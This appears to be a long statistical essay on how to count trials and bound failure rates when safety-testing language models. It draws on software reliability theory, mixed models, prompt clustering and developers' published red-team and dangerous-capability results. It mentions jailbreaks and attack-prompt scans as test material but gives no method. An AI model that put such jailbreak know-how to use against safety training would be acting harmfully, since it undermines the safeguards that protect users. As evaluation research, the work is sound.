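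Daniels and Tudor doubt that real software has a constant failure probability. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

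Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples break the conditions required for using the formula. He is right about both programs. The counter keeps its value from one use to the next, so the 65,535 uses form one long run, not 65,535 trials. The 35,040 hours contain no leap day, so they are not a random draw from the dates on which people will use the program. But Daniels and Tudor list nearly the same conditions, including an identical operational profile and a reliable system for recording faults. The two sides disagree about how often a tester can know that software meets these conditions, and there Ladkin and Littlewood's own examples give the sceptics a good deal of support.

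### Any change starts the count again

Daniels and Tudor also require that nobody change the software during the test. If someone does, the test has to start again, unless there is a good argument that the change doesn't invalidate the earlier data. The final claim covers only the tested version, on the same hardware. Engineers follow the same rule when they test airframes under stress. Repairing faults during the test doesn't make up for the failures. If a program fails ten times in 10,000 hours and someone fixes each fault, it has no known defects at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect it to show new ones in the next 10,000 hours. Strigini and Littlewood add that a repair may miss the fault or introduce another.

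Lin writes that evidence of a language model's reliability expires with each new version, and cites researchers who found that GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. Providers can also update a model without changing its public name, so a tester has to record the exact version. Even then, people may mean different things by the name. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that researchers use "ChatGPT" for the character that users meet by default, for the model together with its sampling settings and web interface, and for the bare model. A clean test of one of these does not count as a clean test of the others.

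An update doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Lin also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months and across two versions. But a test run before an update can't show whether that update changed the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, changes a model's parameters and so makes a new unit. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness in four fine-tuned models rose, or stayed at its raised level, as the training continued. A clean safety test of an original model would have been a poor guide to its fine-tuned version.

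A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation. Changing it doesn't change the model's parameters, so in the engineers' terms the program is the same and only the inputs differ. But the system prompt is part of every input, so a test under one system prompt shares no inputs with a service that runs under another. The tester can solve this by randomly sampling the system prompts that companies use, together with their users' requests. The claim is then about the average across those companies.

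Quantised copies weaken the premise that all copies of a model are the same item. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer digits to save memory. A quantised copy usually has the same name as the original, but it does different arithmetic and may choose different tokens, so under the engineers' rule it needs its own test.

A developer can try to carry the old evidence over by showing that the new version behaves like the old one. If the two versions get different verdicts on a share d of requests, the new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus d. But d also has to be estimated by testing. Suppose the old version passed 59 random requests, and on another 59 the two versions got the same verdict every time. The old failure rate and d then each have an upper limit of 4.95% at 95% confidence, which together limit the new version's failure rate to 9.9% at 90% confidence. If the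 new version passed 59 random requests itself, the limit would be 4.95% at 95% confidence, with less work. Carrying evidence over is therefore worthwhile only when comparing responses takes much less work than judging them, for example when a program can check thousands of pairs for identical text.

### How much training runs differ

The limit of 95% for future models assumes that the tester knows nothing about how much models from one training process vary. Researchers can measure this variation by training several models that differ only in the random seed, and a few have done so for safety behaviour.

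In the 2025 fine-tuning study, researchers trained five models for each setting. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained for four passes through the Dolly instruction dataset, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. At temperature 0.7, randomness in the responses adds to the randomness from training. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with three recipes, using two seeds for each, and compared the pairs after every pass through the data. The largest differences between seeds were 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8 points in the rate of refusals of harmless ones.

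These gaps are far smaller than the 95% limit allows, which suggests that testing one model can reveal more about others from the same recipe than the formula alone implies. The gaps can still be much larger than the uncertainty about a single model's failure rate. Suppose 1,000 independent responses with no failures limit a model's failure rate to 0.3%. If the next model from the same recipe could be 2.3 points worse, its limit would be 2.6%, almost all of it due to the difference between runs. Another 10,000 responses from the first model would hardly change this.

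The 2.3-point figure is not a safe ceiling either. If training runs are independent and no two score exactly the same, a third run has a two in three chance of falling outside the range of the first two, and a sixth has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times for reasoning in Greek, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of the models' average scores was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for it extended from 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Neither behaviour is a safety measure, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that a model's refusals are stable because its test scores are.

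Two models with the same failure rate may still fail on different prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares refusals across training runs that share one data recipe, and reports that different jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get past a model's safety training, succeed against different runs. The runs' weaknesses probably overlap in part, since the paper also cites earlier work in which the same prompts tended to be the harder or easier jailbreaks across quite different models.

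Whether two runs fail on the same prompts matters to a developer who repairs faults one at a time. Suppose each run fails on 5% of the prompts in a pool, and the developer finds and blocks every prompt that breaks the first. If the second run fails on the same prompts, the block makes it safe on the whole pool too. If its failures are unrelated to those of the first, it still fails on about 5% of the remaining prompts. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that two runs produce the same model. The paper cites studies in which image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models diverged with every seed fixed, because of tiny differences in the arithmetic.

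All of these measurements come from models far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and mostly from fine-tuning instead of full training runs. Training a large model 59 times to test the recipe would be prohibitively expensive. But a company that lets customers fine-tune its model already has a population of models. It can draw 59 of them at random, take one random request from each customer's log, and judge the responses, so each trial comes from a separately made unit. If none of the responses breaks the rule, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate across customers' models is 4.95%.

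## The view that dependence should be modelled, whatever the unit

Even 59 fine-tuned models drawn at random from a company's customers would not be fully independent, because they all started as the same base model. Other possible units have similar problems. Responses may share a prompt, prompts may share a writer, and conversations may share a tester or a busy server. Some statisticians conclude that no level of the data is fully independent, so it is a mistake to look for the right unit to count. They think the tester should keep every observation, describe how the observations depend on one another, and calculate the limit from that description.

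Supporters of this view mainly argue that counting trials either discards information or overstates how much there is. If six prompts with ten responses each produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9% if every response counts and 39.3% if only prompts count. The first limit corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0 and the second to a correlation of 1. Most real data will fall somewhere between, and a model of the dependence can give a limit between these two.

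### The chance of a clean test when responses resemble each other

The simplest such model is the *beta-binomial*. Each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average failure rate is p = a/(a + b). The variance of the rates is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1), so the intraclass correlation, written ρ from here on, is 1/(a + b + 1).

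The first response to a randomly drawn prompt passes with probability b/(a + b), which is 1 − p. A pass is mild evidence that the prompt is a safe one, and the mathematics of the beta distribution handles this by adding 1 to b. After j passes, the chance that the next response also passes is therefore (b + j)/(a + b + j). Multiplying these chances for m responses, and replacing a and b by p and ρ, gives the chance that the whole cluster is clean:

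P(clean) = ∏ [1 − p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ)], for j = 0 to m − 1

If ρ is 0, every factor is 1 − p and the product reduces to the success-run formula. As ρ approaches 1, every factor after the first approaches 1, so the extra responses add almost no information.

Suppose p is 5% and ρ is 0.5. The first response to a prompt has a 5% chance of failing. If it passes, the second has a 2.5% chance of failing, and if the first nine pass, the tenth has a 0.5% chance. Fifty-nine responses to one prompt all pass about 79% of the time, whereas 59 independent trials would all pass 4.85% of the time. Ten responses to one prompt all pass 86% of the time, so ten responses to each of six prompts all pass with probability 0.862^6, or 41%. To bring the chance that every response passes below 5%, the tester needs 21 prompts with ten responses each, or more than 10^25 responses to a single prompt.

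The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, with ten responses per prompt. The second column gives the chance that six prompts produce no failures when the true failure rate is 5%.

| ρ | Chance that 6 prompts are clean | 95% upper limit after 6 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for 95/95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 7.0% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 19.4% | 9.0% | 11 |
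| 0.5 | 41.0% | 16.3% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 67.2% | 33.0% | 46 |
| 1 | 73.5% | 39.3% | 59 |

A tester who knew that ρ was 0.2 could make the 95/95 claim with 11 prompts and ten responses to each, instead of 59 prompts and one response to each. Modelling the dependence therefore saves prompts but requires 110 responses instead of 59, so it is worthwhile only if prompts are expensive compared with responses. They may be if each prompt is a working computer environment that engineers have to build for an agent.

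### Why a clean test can't supply the correlation

The tester can estimate ρ only by checking whether failures cluster within a few prompts. If a test has no failures, every value of ρ fits the data equally well, because a model that never breaks the rule would always produce that result, whatever ρ is.

Bayesian updating, which revises prior beliefs using the test results, doesn't solve this. Suppose a tester begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of 60 passes from six prompts is then 1 in 61 if ρ is 0, and 1 in 7 if ρ is 1. The clean test therefore multiplies the odds of perfect correlation over independence by almost nine. This happens only because a model that often fails is more likely to pass all 60 times if its responses are perfectly correlated, not because the tester has seen any two responses agree in a way that is informative about correlation.

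ρ therefore has to be estimated from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, from a looser rule that the model breaks more often, or from other models on the same prompts. In each case, the evaluator has to argue that the correlation carries over. For example, safety training might remove most scattered failures but leave a few prompts on which the model fails nearly every time. The new version would then have a lower failure rate and a higher ρ than the old one.

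### Mixed models

A *mixed model* describes clustered data more flexibly. It contains fixed effects, which are quantities the analyst wants to estimate, and random effects, which are shifts shared by all observations in a cluster. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes their use in defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than on others. A random shift for each day accounts for this variation and lets the results apply beyond the days tested. Someone testing a language model over several days could account for changes in server load the same way.

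For pass/fail data, the model works with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike a probability. In its simplest form, the failure rate p_i of prompt i satisfies

ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = β + u_i

where β is the typical level and u_i is the prompt's own shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0, all prompts have the same failure rate. A large σ means that they differ greatly, so responses to the same prompt resemble one another.

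Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply models of this family to language-model benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 commercial models that answered questions from three benchmarks. They also compared the mixed model with methods that average the scores directly, estimating performance on all questions similar to those in a benchmark, not only the listed ones. The estimates were similar, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower.

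The mixed model also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and a model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, illustrates this with two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Ten responses to one table question therefore add less information than ten to one logic question. Two safety tests with the same failure rate could differ in the same way, and would then need different numbers of prompts.

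NIST acknowledges that mixed models, which give the narrower intervals, rely on more assumptions than direct averages do, though they also provide some means of checking them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviewers of scientific papers, shows how much these assumptions can matter. When the analysis averaged the results for each paper first, the difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best-rated human reviewer had a p-value of 0.046. A mixed model of the individual review items, with one random shift per paper, gave a p-value below 0.001. The paper attributes this to the greater statistical power of modelling items directly. But the model has no term for a reviewer's advantage that varies from paper to paper, and if the advantage does vary, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence.

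Neither the narrower intervals nor the checks help when a test has no failures, because the best-fitting β is then minus infinity and any σ fits. A tester who borrows a correlation from another study's mixed model also needs to check its scale, because analysts often report it for the log-odds, which is not the ρ in the beta-binomial formula.

### Grouping prompts by their text

A mixed model requires the analyst to specify which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London that appeared at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) determine this from the text of the prompts. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a small language model assigns to each prompt so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

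They first checked whether benchmark prompts form groups, using the Hopkins statistic. It compares how close prompts lie to their nearest neighbours with how close points placed at random in the same space lie to the nearest prompt. A value near 0.5 means no more clustering than chance, and a value near 1 means strong clustering. All 15 sets of prompts scored above 0.6, and the highest, a set of world-history questions, scored 0.896. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, since text on any subject is unlikely to spread evenly through the space. They also reflect only the wording of the prompts, not any model's answers.

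Their statistical model then works as follows:

1. It treats the number of clusters, S, as unknown, with a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. For each possible S, a standard algorithm divides the prompts into S groups with similar embeddings.
3. All prompts in a group have the same failure rate, which could beforehand be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability.
4. The model gives more weight to values of S whose groups explain the results better.
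5. The overall failure rate is the plain average of the groups' rates, so a group of twenty near-copies counts no more than a group of one.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba, answered each prompt 25 times. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-back results by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods. It also improved the log predictive density, a measure of how much probability a statistical model assigns to the observed results, by 20 to 450 units. The researchers conclude that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent observations by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

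The largest reduction in error came on 58 prompts that try to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal. By simple averages, these attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With clustering, the figures were 26% and 24%, so most of the difference disappeared. When people assigned the clusters by hand, the figures were 20% and 23%. This reversed the order, so which model looked safer depended on how the prompts were clustered.

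Clustering narrowed the interval for Mamba on these prompts from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the method is meant to correct for having fewer independent observations. The simple interval is about as wide as expected if the 58 prompts were random draws. The clustered interval describes uncertainty about the average over the groups the algorithm found, and doesn't allow for kinds of attack missing from the list. It is closer to an interval for a fixed list of prompts, with the prompts weighted differently.

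Llewellyn and colleagues chose attacks that sometimes succeeded, and a test with no failures would be a hard case for their statistical model. Suppose that six prompts with ten responses each produce no failures. The model treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, so one shared rate close to zero is much more probable than six separate rates all close to zero. By the paper's formulas, the chance that all six prompts form one cluster rises from 5% before the test to more than 70% after it. If they do form one cluster, all 60 responses count as independent trials, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.8%. After a test with no failures, the model therefore gives most of its weight to counting every response, whether or not the prompts really resemble each other.

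### When each run depends on the one before

The turns of a conversation and the successive runs of a program have a natural order, unlike prompts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, argue that independence is always an assumption, because nobody knows for certain that it holds. They prefer to include this doubt in the calculation. In that paper and its 2023 sequel, they use a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973.

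The Klotz model has two parameters. One is the failure rate p, and the other, λ, is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate. For the overall rate to stay at p, a run that follows a success must fail with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n clean runs is therefore

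(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

In the Klotz model, a failure rate of 5% and a λ of 52.5% give a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring runs. The chance of a failure right after a success is then 2.5%, so 59 runs are all clean 22% of the time, and a 95/95 claim needs 118 clean runs instead of the usual 59. The same correlation among responses to one prompt has a much larger effect, with 59 clean results occurring 79% of the time. The effects differ because the influence of one run in the Klotz model fades as more runs follow it, while the hundredth response to a prompt still shares that prompt with the first.

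The exception is λ = 1, where a program repeats its first result on every later trial, so the chance of a clean test is 1 − p however long the test is. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts carry 3.8 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, dividing the odds of the higher rate by about 14. She restricts the formula to approximately independent trials. With perfect correlation, the same prompts would divide the odds by 1.005.

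### How clean tests can lower confidence

An assessor who sees only successes cannot tell which λ is right, so Salako and Zhao treat λ as a matter of belief. Their "confidence" is the Bayesian probability that the failure rate is below the required limit, given the test results and the assessor's prior beliefs. Bayesian methods normally require a full prior distribution, which few assessors could justify, but *conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few statements of belief. It gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would produce.

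In their first example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also states how likely it is that the outcomes are positively or negatively dependent. For a test with no failures, the worst-case prior then contains three main possibilities:

- The system meets the developers' goal, but only just, with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. This has the assessor's 75%.
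- The system is slightly worse than the required limit of 1 in 10,000, and its runs are perfectly correlated. This has all the probability that the assessor gave to positive dependence.
- The system is slightly worse than the required limit, and its runs are independent. This has the rest.

Confidence rises at first, as clean tests rule out the third possibility. They can't rule out the second, because a perfectly correlated system with that failure rate passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999. Eventually confidence falls, even though the system has never failed, because the clean tests start to count against the first possibility. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands will probably fail at some point in several hundred thousand.

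The table applies Salako and Zhao's formula to an assessor who gives positive dependence a prior probability of 1%.

| Clean tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 200,000 | above 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 78.9% |
| 400,000 | above 99.9% | 57.9% |

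After about 320,000 clean tests, this assessor is less confident than before the first one. Confidence can also fall with the smaller numbers of trials used for a 95/95 claim. Another assessor might be 75% confident that a model breaks the rule in at most 0.5% of trials, and give positive dependence a 5% chance. That second assessor would be 91% confident that the rate is below 5% after 59 clean trials, but 78% confident after 300.

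Salako and Zhao suggest that perfect correlation could have ordinary causes. The test cases may all have been easy, the procedure that generated them may never produce the kind of input that causes failures, or the judge may be missing real failures. Any of these would produce a long clean record, and more tests of the same kind can't rule them out. Other evidence can, such as whether the judge catches known breaches mixed into the responses.

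The fall in confidence also depends on the belief that the system is imperfect. If the assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system contains no faults at all, passing more tests never lowers confidence, because a perfect system would pass them all. Confidence still doesn't reach 100%, and levels off at 98.6% if the assessor sees a 1% chance of positive dependence. If that chance is 30% or more, confidence stays at about 70% however many tests the system passes. Salako and Zhao say that machine-learning software, such as that in self-driving cars, can't be expected to be free of faults, and the same surely applies to language models.

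A few failures can help build confidence. A perfectly correlated system would produce only successes or only failures, so one failure followed by many clean runs rules that out, and confidence can then approach certainty. But each failure greatly increases the number of clean runs needed, especially if the failures come one after another. If the assessor was too sure of positive dependence beforehand, isolated failures permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero.

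### When assuming independence is cautious

Salako and Zhao don't conclude that assuming independence is always rash. In the table, the two assessors differ by less than a point after 10,000 tests. In another example, an assessor with a strong prior belief in independence has almost the lowest confidence of all the assessors they compare, while one who is very sceptical of independence is at first the most optimistic. The two change places after about 40,000 tests. The sceptic's prior gives little probability to a clean run of independent tests, so the sceptic's doubts about the system fall mainly on versions so unreliable that a few passes rule them out. The believer's doubts fall on a system only slightly worse than the limit, which takes far more tests to rule out.

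Assuming independence can also greatly understate the possible failure rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure on a system that can't be perfect, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.7 per 100,000 if independence is certain. With a prior probability of only 0.35% for positive dependence, Salako and Zhao put the limit at 10%, more than 2,000 times higher. The limit rises so much because doubt about independence has used up the 1% of uncertainty that a 99% claim allows, and no amount of clean testing can restore it. Prior belief in negative dependence made almost no difference.

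### Assumptions that the data can't check

One objection is that these answers come largely from the assumptions. The beta-binomial calculation requires a value of ρ and an assumption about how failure rates are distributed across prompts, and a clean test can't establish either. Suppose that 9.5% of prompts fail 52.5% of the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5, as in the example with the beta distribution. But six prompts with ten responses each are now clean 55% of the time instead of 41%, and the tester needs 30 clean prompts instead of 21.

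*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the shape of the distribution more flexibly by combining several beta distributions. Its estimates from five trials per task closely match a reference based on 80. This is encouraging for data with both successes and failures, but five responses per prompt with no failures would give no information about the shape.

Modelling dependence also moves the independence assumption elsewhere. Llewellyn and colleagues assume that their clusters are independent, and the Klotz model assumes that only the previous run matters and that the dependence never changes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lets related subjects depend on each other but treats whole domains, such as coding and law, as independent, on the grounds that they rely on distinct competencies. That may be reasonable for ability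 but is harder to defend for safety, because a model's tendency to refuse could well affect its behaviour in both coding and law.

People who favour modelling can reply that counting also relies on assumptions, but leaves them unstated. Counting every response as an independent draw from a population of prompts assumes that ρ is 0. A statistical model at least makes the assumed value explicit, so others can dispute it and the tester can try several values. If the claim holds for all the plausible ones, the choice between them doesn't matter.

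This reply works best when the tester looks for the worst case, as Salako and Zhao do, instead of the most natural curve. The pattern with two kinds of prompt is the worst case, since no other pattern with the same average and ρ makes a clean test more likely. A tester with good evidence that ρ is at most 0.5 can therefore make the 95/95 claim after 30 randomly drawn prompts with ten clean responses each, whatever the shape of the distribution. Without any evidence about ρ, the tester has to allow for a value of 1 and needs 59 prompts again.

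## What counts as a failure, and which population the claim is about

The tester who needs 59 prompts wants to make a claim about prompts that nobody has tried, while a tester who wants to make a claim only about the prompts on a fixed list can do so with 59 responses. Both are right, because they are bounding different failure rates. Much of the dispute about what counts as a trial arises this way, since people who count responses, prompts or conversations often have different target quantities in mind. A target quantity is the exact failure rate the tester wants to bound. To fix it, the tester has to decide which population the rate covers and which event counts as a failure.

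### A fixed list, or everything like it

In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a benchmark score. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often publish a single percentage without saying which they mean.

The upper limit on a model's failure rate depends on whether the claim covers only the prompts tested or the population they were drawn from. If a model gives ten responses to each of 59 randomly drawn prompts and none fails, the 95% upper limit is 0.51% for those prompts but 4.95% for the population.

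The choice of population also affects confidence intervals when a test does find failures. NIST's summary shows this for some of its 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the questions' results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the listed questions, it gave much wider intervals than a method that uses repeated responses to each question. For generalized accuracy, which covers questions of that kind, its intervals were valid but still the widest. Using repeated responses narrowed them, and a mixed model narrowed them further. The intervals for generalized accuracy were also wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so one model may be significantly better than another on the listed questions but not on questions of that kind.

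The simplest method is too cautious for a fixed list because it treats differences between questions as chance. When the test is repeated with the same questions, the score varies only because the model is inconsistent on each question, which is the other part of Miller's variance. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score is exactly 50% every time, but treating the responses as independent would give them the variance of coin tosses.

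A tester who pools all the responses and treats them as independent can get the wrong interval both for the fixed set of problems and for new problems. Ye cites work by Zhou and others on tests of code writing, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. An intraclass correlation of 0.75 with five responses per problem would explain both errors. At that correlation, only a quarter of the variance comes from variation among responses to the same problem, so the pooled standard error is too large for the fixed set by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.75) = 2. For new problems, it is too small by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + 4 × 0.75), which is also 2.

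The error can be much smaller on other benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, and reports 1,000 simulated repeat evaluations on a fixed set of questions, with four responses per question. The pooled 95% interval contained the true value in 95.99% of them. The interval is therefore only slightly too wide for that set, but the simulation can't show how it would perform on new questions.

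Ye recommends the fixed target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection. The wider target is right when the problems represent a population of tasks. Safety claims usually need the wider target, because people who use or attack a model don't limit themselves to the tester's list.

Even generalized accuracy can differ from performance in real use, because users may send requests quite unlike those in the benchmark. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On a similarity measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the users' queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. A clean result on the benchmarks therefore can't be assumed to hold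 for users' requests.

Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary use. The designers of these benchmarks meant their prompts to resemble what real attackers send, and the prompts may do so closely even if they look nothing like everyday queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

### How the failure definition changes the trial

Suppose that, over all prompts, 1% of a model's responses are harmful. A tester collects 30 responses to a randomly chosen prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if any of them is harmful. If the responses are independent, the chance of a failure is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If the 30 responses always agree, because 1% of prompts always produce harmful responses and the others never do, the chance is 1%. The beta-binomial formula gives values in between, such as 12.7% for an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 3.9% for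 0.5.

The table compares this definition with three others, again assuming that 1% of all responses, or of all attempts in a campaign, are failures.

| What counts as a failure | One trial | Responses or attempts in 59 trials | Chance that a trial fails if outcomes are independent | Chance if outcomes always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful response | One response | 59 | 1% | 1% |
| Any harmful response among 30 to one prompt | One prompt with 30 responses | 1,770 | 26% | 1% |
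| A harmful step in a conversation of 20 turns | One conversation | 1,180 | 18% | 1% |
| A success in a campaign of 100 attempts | One campaign | 5,900 | 63% | 1% |

Fifty-nine trials without a failure give an upper limit of 4.95% in every row, but each row's limit applies to a different rate. The definition of failure also affects how hard the test is to pass. A model that produces 1% harmful responses has a 55% chance of producing 59 single responses without a failure. If the responses within each batch always agree, it has the same chance of producing 59 batches of 30 without a failure. If all the responses are independent, that chance is about 1 in 50 million.

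Each definition of failure measures a different risk. The failure rate per response describes the risk to a user who asks once and reads the answer. The chance of at least one failure in 30 responses better describes the risk from someone who wants a harmful answer and keeps asking until the model complies. A tester can choose the number of responses to match how many times the service lets people retry.

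For a given failure rate per response, assuming independence gives the highest possible chance of at least one failure among fresh responses to one prompt. This doesn't hold for a red-teaming campaign, where a tester might always succeed on the hundredth attempt and never earlier. That tester's success rate would be 1% per attempt and 100% per campaign, while independence would predict about 63% per campaign.

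A low limit on one of these rates may still allow another to be high. Suppose a tester collects one response to each of 59 randomly drawn prompts and sees no failure. The upper limit on the failure rate per response is then 4.95%, but the chance of at least one failure in 30 responses to a prompt could still be as high as 78%. If the tester instead collects 30 responses to each prompt and sees no failure, the 4.95% limit applies to the chance of at least one failure in a batch of 30. It also covers the rate per response, just as the limit for conversations covered the share of turns.

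Ye describes a similar limitation for *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If k is much larger than the number of attempts in the test, the data give a useful lower limit on pass@k but hardly any upper limit, because a problem that the model never solved may still have a small chance of success. The same applies to harmful responses. If each of 59 prompts fails 0.1% of the time and the test collects ten responses to each, all 590 responses will be clean 55% of the time. But 1,000 responses to any one of those prompts will include at least one failure 63% of the time. Under the still stricter definition that a prompt fails if it could *ever* lead to a breach, no finite number of clean responses gives a useful upper limit on the share of failing prompts.

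### Four flagged prompts out of 328

A published result can settle one of these questions and leave another open, as an older example shows. According to Kaur, Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 describes a test on 328 prompts that Anthropic had held out. In four cases, the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur calls this statement genuinely informative.

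But the model answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,640 responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. If the flag depended on an average over the five, unflagged prompts could also contain harmful responses, and this range would be wrong. Anthropic also noted that a jailbreak had disrupted about half of the responses in one of the four cases. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of the correlation within a cluster.

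Kaur thinks the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, not prompts. That is true for the average user, but the rate per prompt better describes the risk from an attacker who retries. Both rates are legitimate targets, and reporting the number of harmful responses alongside the number of flagged prompts would have covered both. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2*, instead reported a ratio from an internal red-team evaluation, saying that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses.

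Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers of leading models. She found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none with the information about dependence that readers would need to interpret it. In her reporting form, she therefore asks evaluators to count failures in the same unit as trials and to state how many responses they collected for each prompt.

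### Zeros with different denominators

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, compares results at or near zero that developers have reported. Singh searched for documents published between January 2025 and August 2026 and selected one claim for each of eight developers, preferring the earliest document that gave a count and a result at or near zero. The three claims that included a count and a unit concern dangerous abilities, so solving a task counts against the model.

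In OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, the model succeeded in none of 10 runs of the same task. By the success-run formula, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is 25.9%. This limit applies only to that task.

Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a result of 0 out of 4 on reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. Anthropic scored these by pass@30, so each trial is a task with 30 attempts. The upper limit on the average chance of solving such a task within 30 attempts is 52.7%. Counting all 120 attempts as trials gives an upper limit of 2.5%, but this applies to the chance of success per attempt. The two limits are equivalent if attempts are independent.

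Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports that the model solved none of 13 hacking challenges. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and the model got between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. Treating each challenge as a trial gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 20.6% on the success rate. But the trials differ, because the model has more chances to succeed with 30 attempts than with 5. The limit therefore doesn't directly apply to how the model would do with 30 attempts at every challenge.

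The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm content from its Phi-4-Mini model. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, readers can't tell whether there were no failures or, for example, four in 1,000 responses, which would also round to 0%. For the eighth developer, Mistral AI, Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

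The audit shows that readers can't compare these zeros directly, because ten runs on one task, four tasks with 30 attempts each and an unexplained 0% have no common unit. As Singh acknowledges, it can't show how common these practices are, because it took one claim per developer and favoured zeros. A developer that left out the denominator in one claim may report it in others.

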